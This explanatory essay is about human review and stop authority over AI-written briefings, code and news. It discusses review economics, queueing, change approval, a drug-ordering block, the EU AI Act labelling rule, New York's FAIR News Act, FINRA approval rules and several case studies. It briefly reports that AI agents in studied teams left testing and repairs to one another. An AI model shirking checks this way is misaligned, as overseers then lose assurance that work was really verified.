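False alarms from software can mislead reviewers in the same way. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. On scans where the AI had raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 7 of 30 readings with the markings and 19 of 30 without them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way, which is one more reason to let an expert clear the holds that software places.

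The strain on editors, which the Reuters Institute reported at Scroll, is harder to express in money. Tired reviewers will presumably also miss more.

Finally, authors may take less care if they expect someone else to check their work. The nearest evidence comes from the AI teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, in which agents left testing and repairs to one another. Human authors may not do the same, because they have reputations to protect. If they do, appointing a reviewer will increase the number of faults the reviewer has to find.

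### When review pays

Reviewing a briefing pays, on average, when

*p · d · L > c + (1 − p) · f · D*

where:

- *p* is the chance that the briefing has a serious fault
- *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches the fault
- *L* is the loss if the faulty briefing is published
- *c* is the cost of the review
- *f* is the chance that the reviewer stops a sound briefing
- *D* is the cost of stopping a sound briefing

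The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. The right side is the reviewer's time plus the average loss from needless holds. Needless holds can happen only when the briefing is sound, so their term includes the factor (1 − *p*).

Suppose that 2% of the institute's briefings have a serious fault and the reviewer catches 60% of them. Each review costs $40, the reviewer wrongly stops 5% of sound briefings, and each needless hold costs $500. The expected cost of reviewing a briefing is then $40 + 0.98 × 0.05 × $500, or $64.50. If a faulty briefing on housing benefit could do $50,000 of damage, the expected benefit of review is 0.02 × 0.6 × $50,000, or $600, well above the cost. If a faulty briefing on library opening hours could do $1,000 of damage, the expected benefit is only $12. Review breaks even when the possible damage is about $5,375.

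This fairly good reviewer will still stop about four sound briefings for every faulty one, because sound briefings are much more common. A director who sees only the stopped briefings may conclude that the reviewer is too cautious, even though the reviewer is saving the institute money.

The break-even point depends heavily on the catch rate. If the reviewer caught only 15% of faults, about the share of invented references that disappeared between preprint and journal, a review would pay for itself only when a faulty draft would lose more than $21,500. Review would also save less if authors relied on it and became careless. For a briefing that would lose $50,000 if faulty, the expected loss without review would be $1,000 if authors stayed careful and 2% of drafts were faulty. If relying on the reviewer raised that share to 4%, the expected loss with review would be $800. The benefit of review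 would then fall from $600 to $200, and it would disappear if the share reached 5%.

Briefings that could do more damage should therefore get more review. Suppose eight of the 40 weekly briefings could each do $50,000 of damage and the other 32 could each do $1,000. Reviewing all 40 costs $2,580 a week and prevents losses of $5,184, a gain of $2,604. Reviewing only the eight costs $516 and prevents losses of $4,800, a gain of $4,284. If each review takes an hour, reviewing only the eight also saves 32 hours, some of which the reviewer could spend reading those eight more closely.

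The loss is the hardest number to estimate. The invented books in the Chicago Sun-Times summer reading list damaged the paper's reputation, even though a reading list looks harmless. An institute that sorts briefings by stakes should count embarrassment as well as direct harm, and treat any briefing that names a person as high-stakes.

### How waiting grows

The formula covers the cost of stopping one briefing but leaves out the queue. If nothing can go out until a reviewer has read it, every briefing waits its turn, whether it is faulty or not. In the simplest queue model, the average time from arrival to the end of the review is

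*average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)*

with both rates in briefings per working day. Suppose the institute's reviewer takes 48 minutes on average and so can finish ten briefings in an eight-hour day. If eight arrive each day, a briefing takes 1/(10 − 8), or half a working day. If 9.5 arrive, it takes two days. The number of briefings has risen by less than a fifth, but the time has quadrupled.

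In the model, one reviewer takes draft briefings in the order they arrive. Drafts arrive at random moments but at a steady average rate, and there are many short reviews and a few very long ones. The model gives a long-run average and works only while capacity exceeds arrivals. The institute's drafts all arrive at eight in the morning, so its real waits would differ. Uneven review times also lengthen the wait. If every review took exactly 48 minutes, the average wait at 9.5 arrivals a day would be about one day instead of two.

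A reviewer who is always busy has no spare time for a difficult briefing. If each review took the full hour that the institute allows, capacity would be eight a day, the same as arrivals, and a single morning off sick would create a backlog that never cleared. Even a part-time colleague can shorten the wait considerably. In the same model, with 9.5 briefings arriving a day, raising capacity from 10 to 12 a day cuts the wait from two days to less than half a day.

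### More code than people can read

Software teams already have this problem on a large scale. LinearB's *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down* draws on data from 4,800 teams. According to Larridin's account of LinearB's figures, changes submitted by AI agents waited 1,055 minutes for a reviewer to pick them up, compared with 201 minutes for other changes. At the 75th percentile, changes that people wrote with AI help were 408 lines long, compared with 157 for those written without it. Both companies sell products to engineering managers, so these figures need some caution.

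Academic studies agree that reviewing AI-written code differs from reviewing human-written code, but they disagree about how. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than human ones. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that agents' changes were discussed less and accepted faster.

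Some teams responded by not reviewing at all. In the projects Agarwal and colleagues studied, more than half of the agent-written changes that teams accepted in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share fell to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 AI-written changes in popular projects, although some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

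Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who had used the agent was the only reader of 40.1% of the agents' changes, whereas 21.5% of human-written changes had no independent reader. Agents' code therefore gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Someone who prompts an AI system and then approves its work is closer to an author, for the same reason that the institute doesn't let people release their own briefings.

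Teams can reduce the reviewers' load by asking more of whoever submits the work. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that they were willing to review AI-written code if the change was limited in scope, came with a reason and evidence of testing, and had a person behind it who would answer questions and maintain the code. If the submitter doesn't do this work, the reviewer has to. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of developers' online discussions, quotes one account of reviewers who refuse any change of 500 lines or more. The institute could refuse any draft that doesn't link each figure to its source, which would make every review quicker.

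### Outside approval of software changes

Organisations often respond to a software failure by adding another approval. DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that surveys software teams, tested whether this works in its 2019 report, *Accelerate*. In some organisations, a senior manager or an outside committee, usually called a change advisory board, had to approve significant changes. Respondents from these organisations were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group for software delivery performance.

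DORA looked for a lower rate of failed changes in organisations with formal approval and found no evidence of one, though supporters of formal approval would expect fewer failures in return for the delay. It suggests that when approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release them in large batches. A large batch affects more of the live system at once, so more can go wrong, and DORA's data supported this explanation.

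A survey can't establish that approval boards caused the poor results, because organisations with unreliable software may have created the boards in response to earlier failures. DORA's measure of performance also includes speed, so slow approval lowers the score almost by definition, though this doesn't affect the result on failures. The point about batches has some support from finance, where Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, as quoted by the software company Kosli, found that firms making smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates.

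DORA recommends that another member of the same team approve each change, with automated tests to catch problems early. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group. DORA objects to central boards in *Streamlining change approval* partly because people far from a change may not understand its consequences.

This seems to conflict with the American drug rule, which puts approval in a separate quality unit. The difference may be in what the approver has to know. A quality unit can test a batch against a fixed specification without having helped to make the batch, but a reviewer of code or of a housing briefing has to understand what the work is for. The institute's second expert, who knows the subject but didn't write the draft, is a reasonable compromise between closeness to the work and independence from it.

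### A drug block that worked and was stopped

In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published a randomised trial of a much blunter stop, used in hospitals. It was meant to keep doctors from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Electronic ordering systems can produce so many warnings that doctors start to ignore them, so Strom's team built what Penn Medicine calls a "nearly hard stop". It blocked the order unless the doctor certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

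The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia medical centres to this block or to the usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. The trial began in August 2006. After 111 of the 194 alerts in the group with the block (57.2%), the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 20 of 148 alerts (13.5%) in the other group.

The university's ethics board had at first rejected the trial because the block seemed so clearly better that it would be unethical to withhold it from the comparison group. After about six months the board ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin. None of the four was harmed.

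The trial measured prescriptions, not bleeding, so it can't show whether the block prevented more harm than it risked. But it does show that an effective stop can be dangerous when the work it holds is urgent. Only 342 of some 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs (about 4%) triggered an alert, so even a narrow stop can delay someone who needs an exception. Strom said in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* that hospitals should use hard alerts "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative.

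A publisher could face a similar problem with a flood warning. Suppose a mistake in the warning would cost $50,000, and holding a correct warning for a day would cost $20,000. With the institute's other figures unchanged, the average cost of review rises to $1,020, well above the $600 benefit, so high stakes don't always justify a slow review. The institute could make a mistaken hold much cheaper by having an expert ready to answer within minutes whenever it issues a warning. The Philadelphia hospitals chose a similar approach. By 2010, ordering both drugs triggered a call from a pharmacist, who could discuss whether the patient was an exception.

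### Stopping without approving everything

Much of the burden of review comes from requiring someone to approve every item, which a power to stop doesn't do. Toyota's workers can stop the line without inspecting and signing off every car. DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because reviewers then have too little time for the risky ones. It advises teams to flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny.

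The institute could therefore relax its rule that an expert must release every briefing. The eight high-stakes briefings each week would still need an expert's release. The other 32 would go out at four if they passed the software checks and nobody had paused them. The experts could still stop any of the 32, for instance when a colleague raised a doubt or a check failed.

But people can't stop a fault that nobody has seen, as the Sun-Times found with its bought-in guide. The experts should read a few of the 32 at random each week, both to catch faults and to check the 2% estimate. If the sample turns up more faults than expected, or worse ones, that kind of briefing should again wait for approval.

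The arrangement also means accepting some errors. If 2% of briefings are seriously faulty, about two faulty ones from the low-stakes group would be published every three weeks, minus any that the software and the sample caught. If each causes a loss of $1,000, accepting these errors costs less than reading every briefing in the group. A director who finds the errors unacceptable can have the AI system write fewer briefings, so that the experts have time to read every one.

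## What should be written down, and what does the law require?

The institute now treats its eight high-stakes briefings differently from the other 32. Someone who joins the staff next month can't learn this from the publishing system, and a director who remembers the arrangement differently may believe that the reviewer has overstepped. The institute should therefore write down the arrangement and keep a separate record of what people do under it.

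### Two records

The standing record contains the rules. The institute rarely changes it and keeps it short enough for a colleague to check at ten to four. The decision log contains events, with at least one entry for every briefing, and nobody edits old entries. The institute needs the log to show whether anyone read a briefing or held it, and the standing record to show whether the reviewer had the right to hold it.

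A standing record should state:

- which works it covers, and the release point for each
- who may stop a work, who may release it, and who replaces them when they are away
- what counts as a good enough reason to stop a work
- what happens if nobody decides
- who may override a stop, and how
- how the organisation protects people who stop a work in good faith
- who may change the record, and when it took effect

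The reasons for stopping a work are the easiest part of the record to get wrong. It is safer to let the reviewer stop a work over any serious doubt, and give a few examples, than to write a closed list of faults. With a closed list, a director can argue that a fault isn't on it, which is the argument that stop authority was supposed to prevent.

An entry in the decision log should state:

- which work it concerns and which exact version, identified by its hash
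- when the draft arrived and when someone decided
- what they decided, and their name
- the reason, with the source that supports it
- what happened afterwards

The log includes the arrival time mainly to protect the reviewer. If a draft arrived at 3:40 and went out at 4:00, the log shows that nobody could have checked it properly. Software can fill in everything except the reason. It can also write the entries for low-stakes briefings, and if nobody read a briefing, it should record that plainly. Otherwise someone will later assume that a person approved it.

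A recorded name and time prove only that somebody pressed a button. The institute still needs the drafts with planted errors to find out whether reviewers notice faults.

### The institute's standing record

The whole record fits on one page:

> *Stopping and releasing briefings. In force from 2 November 2026.*
>
> 1. This record covers every briefing, whoever or whatever wrote it. The release point is 4 p.m., when the web page goes live. The email follows at 5 p.m. The director sets these times and the number of briefings, now 40 a week.
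> 2. Any member of staff may pause any briefing, without anyone's agreement, by writing one sentence about what seems wrong.
> 3. The reviewer and the second expert may hold or release briefings. The rota shows who is on duty. Neither may release a briefing that they wrote or prompted.
> 4. Any serious doubt is reason enough, such as a figure that differs from its source, a quotation that nobody can find, or an unfair statement about a person.
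> 5. A briefing is high-stakes if it names a person, or if an error could cause readers to lose their money, home or health. The expert on duty decides each morning which briefings are high-stakes. Those wait until an expert releases them. The others go out at 4 p.m. if they have passed every software check and nobody has paused them.
> 6. The expert on duty answers each pause within an hour. No pause or hold expires. At noon on the next working day the system alerts the other expert, and after a week it files the briefing as abandoned.
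> 7. The director may override a hold, or the deputy if the director is away. Neither may override a hold on a briefing that they wrote or prompted. If the director wrote or prompted it, the chair of the board decides. Whoever overrides a hold writes the reason under the expert's objection before release. An override covers one version. Nobody may override a hold over an invented quotation.
> 8. An expert may refuse drafts that arrive too late to read. The institute does not count stops in anyone's pay or appraisal. Whoever overrides a hold is responsible for the fault that the expert objected to.
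> 9. Only the board may change this record or remove an expert from the role.

The record lists job titles rather than people's names, so it stays correct when someone leaves. The names are in the rota and the log. Staff will probably argue most about the fifth rule, because even an error in a briefing on library opening hours could cost someone money if they travel to a closed library. An expert who sorts the drafts every morning can settle such cases faster than a longer definition could.

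### Two entries in the log

The first entry below records the stop that kept the wrong housing figure from being published. The second is for a briefing on emergency grants for flooded households, which the director released despite the reviewer's hold.

| | A stop | A release after an override |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Housing benefit, high-stakes | Flood grants, high-stakes |
| Version | Hash begins 7c1e90b4 | Hash begins e25d03fa |
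| Draft arrived | Tuesday 10 November 2026, 8:00 a.m. | Thursday 12 November 2026, 8:00 a.m. |
| Decision | 2:30 p.m.: hold, R. Hale (reviewer) | 3:10 p.m.: hold, R. Hale (reviewer). 3:50 p.m.: override and release, T. Brandt (director) |
| Reason | Hale: "Draft says 210,000 households lost the benefit. The ministry's table says 21,000." | Hale: "Draft tells tenants to apply. The council's website says 'residents', but its form says 'homeowners'. Nobody at the council is answering." Brandt: "Applications close at midnight. A tenant who applies in vain loses half an hour. An eligible tenant who doesn't hear of it loses the grant." |
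| Afterwards | Wednesday, 9:40 a.m.: Hale corrected the figure and released the new version (hash begins 41b8f6d2) for 4 p.m. | Friday, 10:15 a.m.: the council confirmed that only homeowners qualify. Hale corrected the page, and Brandt sent subscribers a correction |

The reviewer's doubt about the flood grants was justified. The director, not the reviewer, is accountable for the error, but may still have been right to release the briefing. The log records what each of them knew at ten to four, so the board can judge the decision on that basis and not only on its outcome.

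### The EU's labelling rule

No general law requires publishers to keep either record, but in the EU, human review affects whether they must disclose that a text is AI-generated or AI-altered. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires this disclosure from organisations that use AI systems to generate or alter text and publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control *and* a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

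According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), the European Commission's guidelines on the rule say that matters of public interest include politics, public administration, health, consumer safety and economic developments. The rule covers an AI-generated summary on a newspaper's website of a human-written article about a town council's decision, but not an AI-altered product description that makes no claims about health, safety or sustainability. The exemption for reviewed text doesn't extend to deepfakes, so a podcast that clones its presenters' voices needs a disclosure even if an editor has listened to all of it.

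The rule also applies to organisations outside the EU if people in the EU use what their AI systems produce. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized enterprises. If the institute counts as one and has a turnover of €4 million, it could be fined up to €120,000.

Article 50(4) lets a publisher release AI-written text that nobody has read, as long as the publisher labels it. It doesn't give anyone the power to stop a work. If the institute has European readers, many of the 32 lower-stakes briefings will need a label, since a software check isn't human review. The eight high-stakes briefings won't, because an expert has reviewed them. The institute could add this line to its standing record: "A briefing that no expert has read carries the label 'AI-generated'."

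The exemption gives publishers a reason to review their texts if they think a label will put readers off. A publisher that doesn't mind the label can skip the review. Its readers then know that an AI system wrote the text, but not whether the numbers are right.

### What counts as human review

The European Commission approved the text of its guidelines on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the rule took effect. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) said they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the language versions were ready. The Commission's web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted and offers them in more than 20 languages. They aren't binding, but according to *European Commission Adopts Guidelines on Article 50 Transparency Obligations*,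 a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, they are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rule.

Under the guidelines, human review means that someone with relevant expertise deliberately examines the substance of the text and at least checks the facts. Correcting the spelling or giving cursory approval doesn't count. The data protection test similarly disregards token human involvement. Editorial control means the authority to "approve, alter or reject" the substance, as ContentGrip's *EU AI Act made your agency’s AI review process a legal question* explains.

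Because the law accepts either human review or editorial control, a publisher may be able to claim the exemption even if its reviewer can't reject a text. In the first version of the housing story, the reviewer found the error but could only advise, and the briefing still went out. On a literal reading, that briefing had undergone human review and needed no label, provided the institute accepted editorial responsibility for it. A regulator might well object to a publisher ignoring its own reviewer, but the wording doesn't clearly rule out the exemption in that case.

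The guidelines are stricter about later changes. If an AI system alters a text after an editor has approved it, the publisher must treat the text as AI-generated again. The institute's hash check already detects such changes.

### The Code of Practice, before and after

A publisher that claims the exemption may have to show that it qualifies. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drawn up by independent experts, describes one way to do so. Signing it is voluntary. Regulators focus on whether signatories follow the Code, although following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Organisations that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance another way and may receive more requests for information.

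The experts changed their minds about how much a publisher should record. Their first draft, from 17 December 2025, called for four pieces of information about a text, which Creatives Unite's *The EU is drafting rules to identify AI-generated content* (2025) lists:

- who held editorial responsibility
- how the publisher had reviewed the text
- when someone approved it
- which version they approved

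A publisher that couldn't produce this record would have had to label the text. The four items amount to a short entry in a decision log. They leave out the reason for the decision and cover only approvals, so a regulator could not have learned from them how often an editor refused approval.

The final Code, published on 10 June 2026, requires signatories to have a policy for human review or editorial control before publication. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and an overview of the procedures and staff devoted to review. Signatories must also publish contact details for whoever is responsible. Under the Code, this "does not entail having to document individual instances" of review.

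An organisation can meet these requirements without saying who may stop a text, what happens if nobody decides, or who may override an objection. It may not have to name an individual, because a company can hold editorial responsibility itself. To satisfy the Code, the institute's one-page record would need only the contact details and a few lines about staffing, but a record limited to those would be little help to a reviewer deciding at ten to four whether to stop a text.

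Media companies that already follow editorial standards under national or EU media rules have even less to do, because they can rely on their existing review procedures. Such procedures can fail, though, and Berlingske's rules didn't keep made-up quotations out of the paper.

### Should publishers have to document every review?

The most obvious objection to the Code's first draft is the paperwork. The law firm Cooley described its governance and documentation requirements as heavy in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* (2025). At two minutes per entry, recording the institute's 40 briefings a week would take about 70 hours a year, and a daily newspaper publishes far more than 40 items a week. There is also a legal objection, because the European Commission maintains that the Code adds no obligations to those in the AI Act, and Article 50(4) requires a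 review but doesn't mention keeping a record of it.

Press freedom is a more serious concern. A government authority with access to a log of approvals could see which editor cleared a story about that government, and when. If the entry gave reasons, it might also help to identify a source. Withholding the log from regulators would prevent them from misusing it. Under the final Code, this commitment must not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of journalists' sources.

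A policy describes what should happen, and several of the publishers in the earlier cases had policies that nobody followed. Suppose a reader complains in March about an article from November. A publisher with no log can only describe its usual procedure, so the regulator can't distinguish an article that an editor checked for an hour from one that nobody opened. This also hurts honest publishers, who can't prove they did the work. The guideline on later AI changes is also hard to enforce if nobody kept the version the editor approved.

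Keeping a log need not create much paperwork. GitHub already records who approved which version of a code change, and a publishing system could do the same for articles in less than two minutes of anyone's time. The concern about press freedom is harder to answer, but it is mainly a reason to restrict who can see the log. Legislators could let publishers keep the log themselves and show a regulator only the entry for the disputed text, after removing any details about sources. The final Code allows signatories to record more than it requires, so the institute can still keep its log, and probably should.

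### New York's FAIR News Act

New York came close to requiring stop authority in newsrooms through the FAIR News Act. Legislators amended the bill twice, so it exists in three versions, called prints.

The first print, which the New York State Senate published in July 2025, covered news content created wholly or materially by generative AI. A human worker with the authority to "approve, deny, or modify" this content would have had to review it before publication. The news organisation would also have had to label anything that AI had substantially created, whereas in the EU a review can replace the label. The print gave the worker formal authority but didn't specify how much time or knowledge they needed, or whether a superior could overrule them. It also contained several protections for journalists, including a ban on employers replacing them with generative AI.

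The second print of the New York State Senate's bill dropped the review and the workplace protections and kept only the label. The Assembly, the legislature's other chamber, took longer to drop them. Its first amended print still had a section on human oversight, but its final print did not, according to the New York State Senate's page of Assembly versions, *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025).

The third print, from 1 June 2026, added enforcement. Under the New York State Senate's text, the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction against a publisher that breaks the rule, and the court can impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The Senate passed this version on 4 June and the Assembly on 5 June, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026) reports votes of 53 to 7 in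 the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly.

The bill no longer requires a human editor to review AI-written news, although press reports have often said it does. The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Assembly's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News*, describes only disclosure. The bill now rewards human involvement only indirectly, by exempting content from the label if it is eligible for copyright registration, since American copyright protects only works with a human author. An editor who thoroughly rewrites an AI draft might therefore make the label unnecessary, but one who reads it carefully and approves it unchanged probably wouldn't.

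Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the FAIR News Act, and by 5 December she had apparently done neither. In November she vetoed a different bill, which would have required AI platforms to warn users that their answers might be inaccurate. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she objected to its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and thought it might violate free-speech protections because it also covered artistic work. The FAIR News Act is narrower because it applies only to news media, but it would also force private organisations to publish a notice about AI. The legislature had passed the vetoed bill almost unanimously, so the large majorities for the FAIR News Act don't guarantee her signature.

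### The free-speech objections

Ethics and Journalism's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) sets out the case against the bill. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objects that the bill makes news organisations label their work with "the government's preferred messaging". He argues that singling out one technology forces news organisations to take a side in a public controversy. He also worries that the injunctions could enable political censorship. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, warns that journalists might hesitate to criticise the officials who enforce the law.

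Legislators removed a provision from the bill that would have let a newsroom worker stop a story, and added one that would let a court stop an unlabelled story. The court's power is limited. The attorney general must give at least five days' notice, the order can cover only violations of the labelling rule, and a publisher could comply by adding the label. For most news stories, the order would come long after publication. But an official chooses which publishers to take to court, and a small news site may not be able to afford a lawyer even if it is in the right.

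Some critics also consider the bill unworkable. A journalism professor at New York University told Ethics and Journalism that nobody can tell how much AI assistance makes an article "substantially" AI-created, or whether using AI to polish the grammar counts. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) argues that the bill would burden the smallest outlets most.

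Supporters reply that voluntary rules are too weak. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, points out that newsrooms can change their own AI guidelines whenever they like and that nobody can enforce them. This is a fair criticism of standing records too, since a board can rewrite a record soon after approving it. But a union can bind an employer without legislation by negotiating the rules into its contract, as Politico's journalists did, and this doesn't involve the government in deciding what a newspaper prints.

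The first print's review requirement would probably have met the same constitutional objections, perhaps in a stronger form. It would have let the state decide what a newsroom must do before publishing a story, whereas a label adds a sentence to the story.

### Named approval in American finance

American brokerage firms already work under a stricter rule than the EU's or New York's. Under Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that regulates them, a registered principal must approve each retail communication before the firm first uses it. A registered principal is a supervisor who has qualified for the role, and a retail communication is written or electronic material that a firm makes available to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days.

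The firm must then keep a copy of the material, the principal's name, the date of approval, the dates of first and last use, and the source of the information in any statistical table or chart. These records cover most of what the EU's first draft would have required and add the sources of the figures, which would have been useful to anyone checking the housing briefing. The rule applies whether a person or an AI system wrote the material.

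A brokerage firm can't replace a principal's approval with a label. If the principal doesn't respond, the firm can't publish the material, whereas under Article 50(4) a publisher whose editor doesn't respond can release the text with a disclosure. FINRA exempts some material from advance approval, including posts in interactive online forums and material that neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm's products or services, but firms must still supervise it. The institute separates high-stakes briefings from others on much the same basis.

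Regulators can demand more of brokers than of newspapers partly because brokers are selling something, and commercial speech, as Rottman notes, has less constitutional protection than editorial decisions. A broker also profits directly if a customer believes a misleading brochure, so there is more reason to require a named person to approve brochures. Neither argument would justify imposing Rule 2210 on a newspaper, but a publisher is free to adopt the rule's methods.

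The rule has weaknesses that a publisher should not copy. The principal works for the firm that wants the brochure published, and a name and a date don't show how carefully anyone read it. Rule 2210 lists records of what a firm used but not of what its principals rejected, so a principal who rejects a third of all drafts and one who approves everything could leave identical files. The institute's log would show the difference because it includes decisions to stop publication.

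## How does authority recorded in advance differ from an improvised stop?

The institute's standing record took effect on 2 November, ten days before the director and the reviewer disagreed about the flood grants. If they had still been writing the override rule that afternoon, with applications closing at midnight, each would have known which wording favoured them.

Three cases show how much it matters when the authority to stop publication is recorded. In 2025, before anyone had reviewed some AI-written papers, the Japanese company Sakana AI agreed to withdraw them. The American news organisation Politico published AI-generated material despite a union contract that required human oversight. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld research findings under arrangements they seem to have largely improvised.

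### A withdrawal agreed before review

Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) describes an experiment at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers gave an AI system a broad topic, and it proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers picked the three they thought best and submitted them unedited. Reviewers knew that three of the workshop's 43 papers might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

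Sakana, the conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers had agreed beforehand to keep all three papers out of the workshop's publications, whatever the reviewers thought. Sakana would withdraw them, and the organisers would automatically reject them once the reviews were in. They agreed to this because researchers had not yet decided whether AI-written papers belonged in the same venues as human-written ones, not because of the papers' quality.

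Reviewers gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. Sakana withdrew it as agreed. The organisers skipped the final assessment, in which they could still have rejected it, so it was never formally accepted.

Without the agreement, the scores could have led to an argument over whether to publish. Sakana believed it had the first entirely AI-generated paper to pass ordinary peer review, and publication would have made the achievement more impressive. Opponents could have pointed out that Sakana's own researchers found citation errors in the papers and thought none of the three good enough for the main conference. Nobody had to settle this, because the decision did not depend on the scores.

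This promise was fairly easy to keep, though, because the stop only kept the paper out of the workshop's publications. Sakana could still announce the scores, and it posted all three papers on GitHub with its own reviews. An agreement to keep a successful paper secret would have been harder to honor.

### A written right at Politico

Politico's journalists ratified their first union contract in 2024. According to the NewsGuild union's press release *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract required management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect members' duties or could lead to layoffs. It also required any AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and include human oversight.

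Politico launched two AI products without the required notice or bargaining. One, Live Summaries, put AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate near the top of the homepage. An arbitrator found that nobody had edited the summaries, that they ran outside the normal content system, and that Politico had not corrected their errors. *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI* (Roush, 2025) reports the union's allegation that someone quietly removed errors without following the usual correction procedure.

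The other product, Capitol AI Report-Builder, went live in March 2025. It wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers, again without editorial review. The union said the product had described Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling that the US Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as current law.

The contract required oversight, but the union's account doesn't mention anyone who could keep a product offline until that oversight was in place. Sixty days' notice would have given the journalists time to object, but management could deny them that time by not giving notice, and if nobody said anything, the product was published. An editor who spotted an error in Live Summaries may not have been able to remove it, because the summaries ran outside the normal system.

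The contract did let the journalists win a case afterwards. They filed their first grievances in August 2024, and the arbitrator ruled on 26 November 2025 that Politico had breached the contract. Negotiations followed, and in May 2026, 21 months after the first grievances, the company agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries (NewsGuild, *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*, 2026). Washington Post staff also called on their employer to pull its AI podcasts, but the Post kept them running.

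These accounts of the ruling come from the winning side. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025) reproduces a staff statement in which management did not dispute the findings. Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its global editor-in-chief, John Harris, wrote that they respected the decision, but also that "we must adapt quickly". Their concern about speed was reasonable, since 60 days is a long time in news. A contract could address it by letting a named editor approve a short trial within a day, while keeping any product without that approval off the site.

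### Withheld findings in cryptography

Encryption protects bank payments and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a practical amount of time. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* presented two attacks found by one of the company's AI models. The first weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the second worked only on a simplified version of a common cipher. Neither threatened any system in use. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June and shared advance copies with the US government.

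Anthropic also asked how researchers should react if a model found an attack that did have an immediate effect in the real world. It left the question open and wrote that the answer would need input from academia, government and industry.

The question was more pressing by 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies considered the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public, but restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

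Both companies already had disclosure policies, but for software flaws. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of publishing details of serious flaws after 30 days, or sooner if a fix is available. Those timelines apply from January 2027, and earlier reports have a 90-day deadline. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) keeps first reports private and sets no strict publication dates. A security programme manager maintains the records.

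Neither policy mentions weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, and the rules would not suit them well. A maintainer can usually fix a software flaw, but replacing a mathematical method means changing every system that uses it. The two companies expect their own move to newer encryption to last into the first half of 2027.

The joint statement makes it possible to sort most of the decisions, at least provisionally:

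| Decision | Earlier basis | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Test models' cryptographic abilities before release | The companies describe this as something they do | Existing practice |
| Report the weaknesses to the government | Both companies' policies favour private reports, but cover software | Existing practice, extended to a new case |
| Consult the government on "what to disclose and when" | Anthropic shared advance copies in July | Partly existing practice |
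| Restrict access to the findings | The companies cite no rule | Made for the occasion |
| Withhold the methods and exact discovery dates | The companies cite no rule | Made for the occasion |
| Add safeguards so that models don't help develop new attacks | The companies cite no rule | Made for the occasion |

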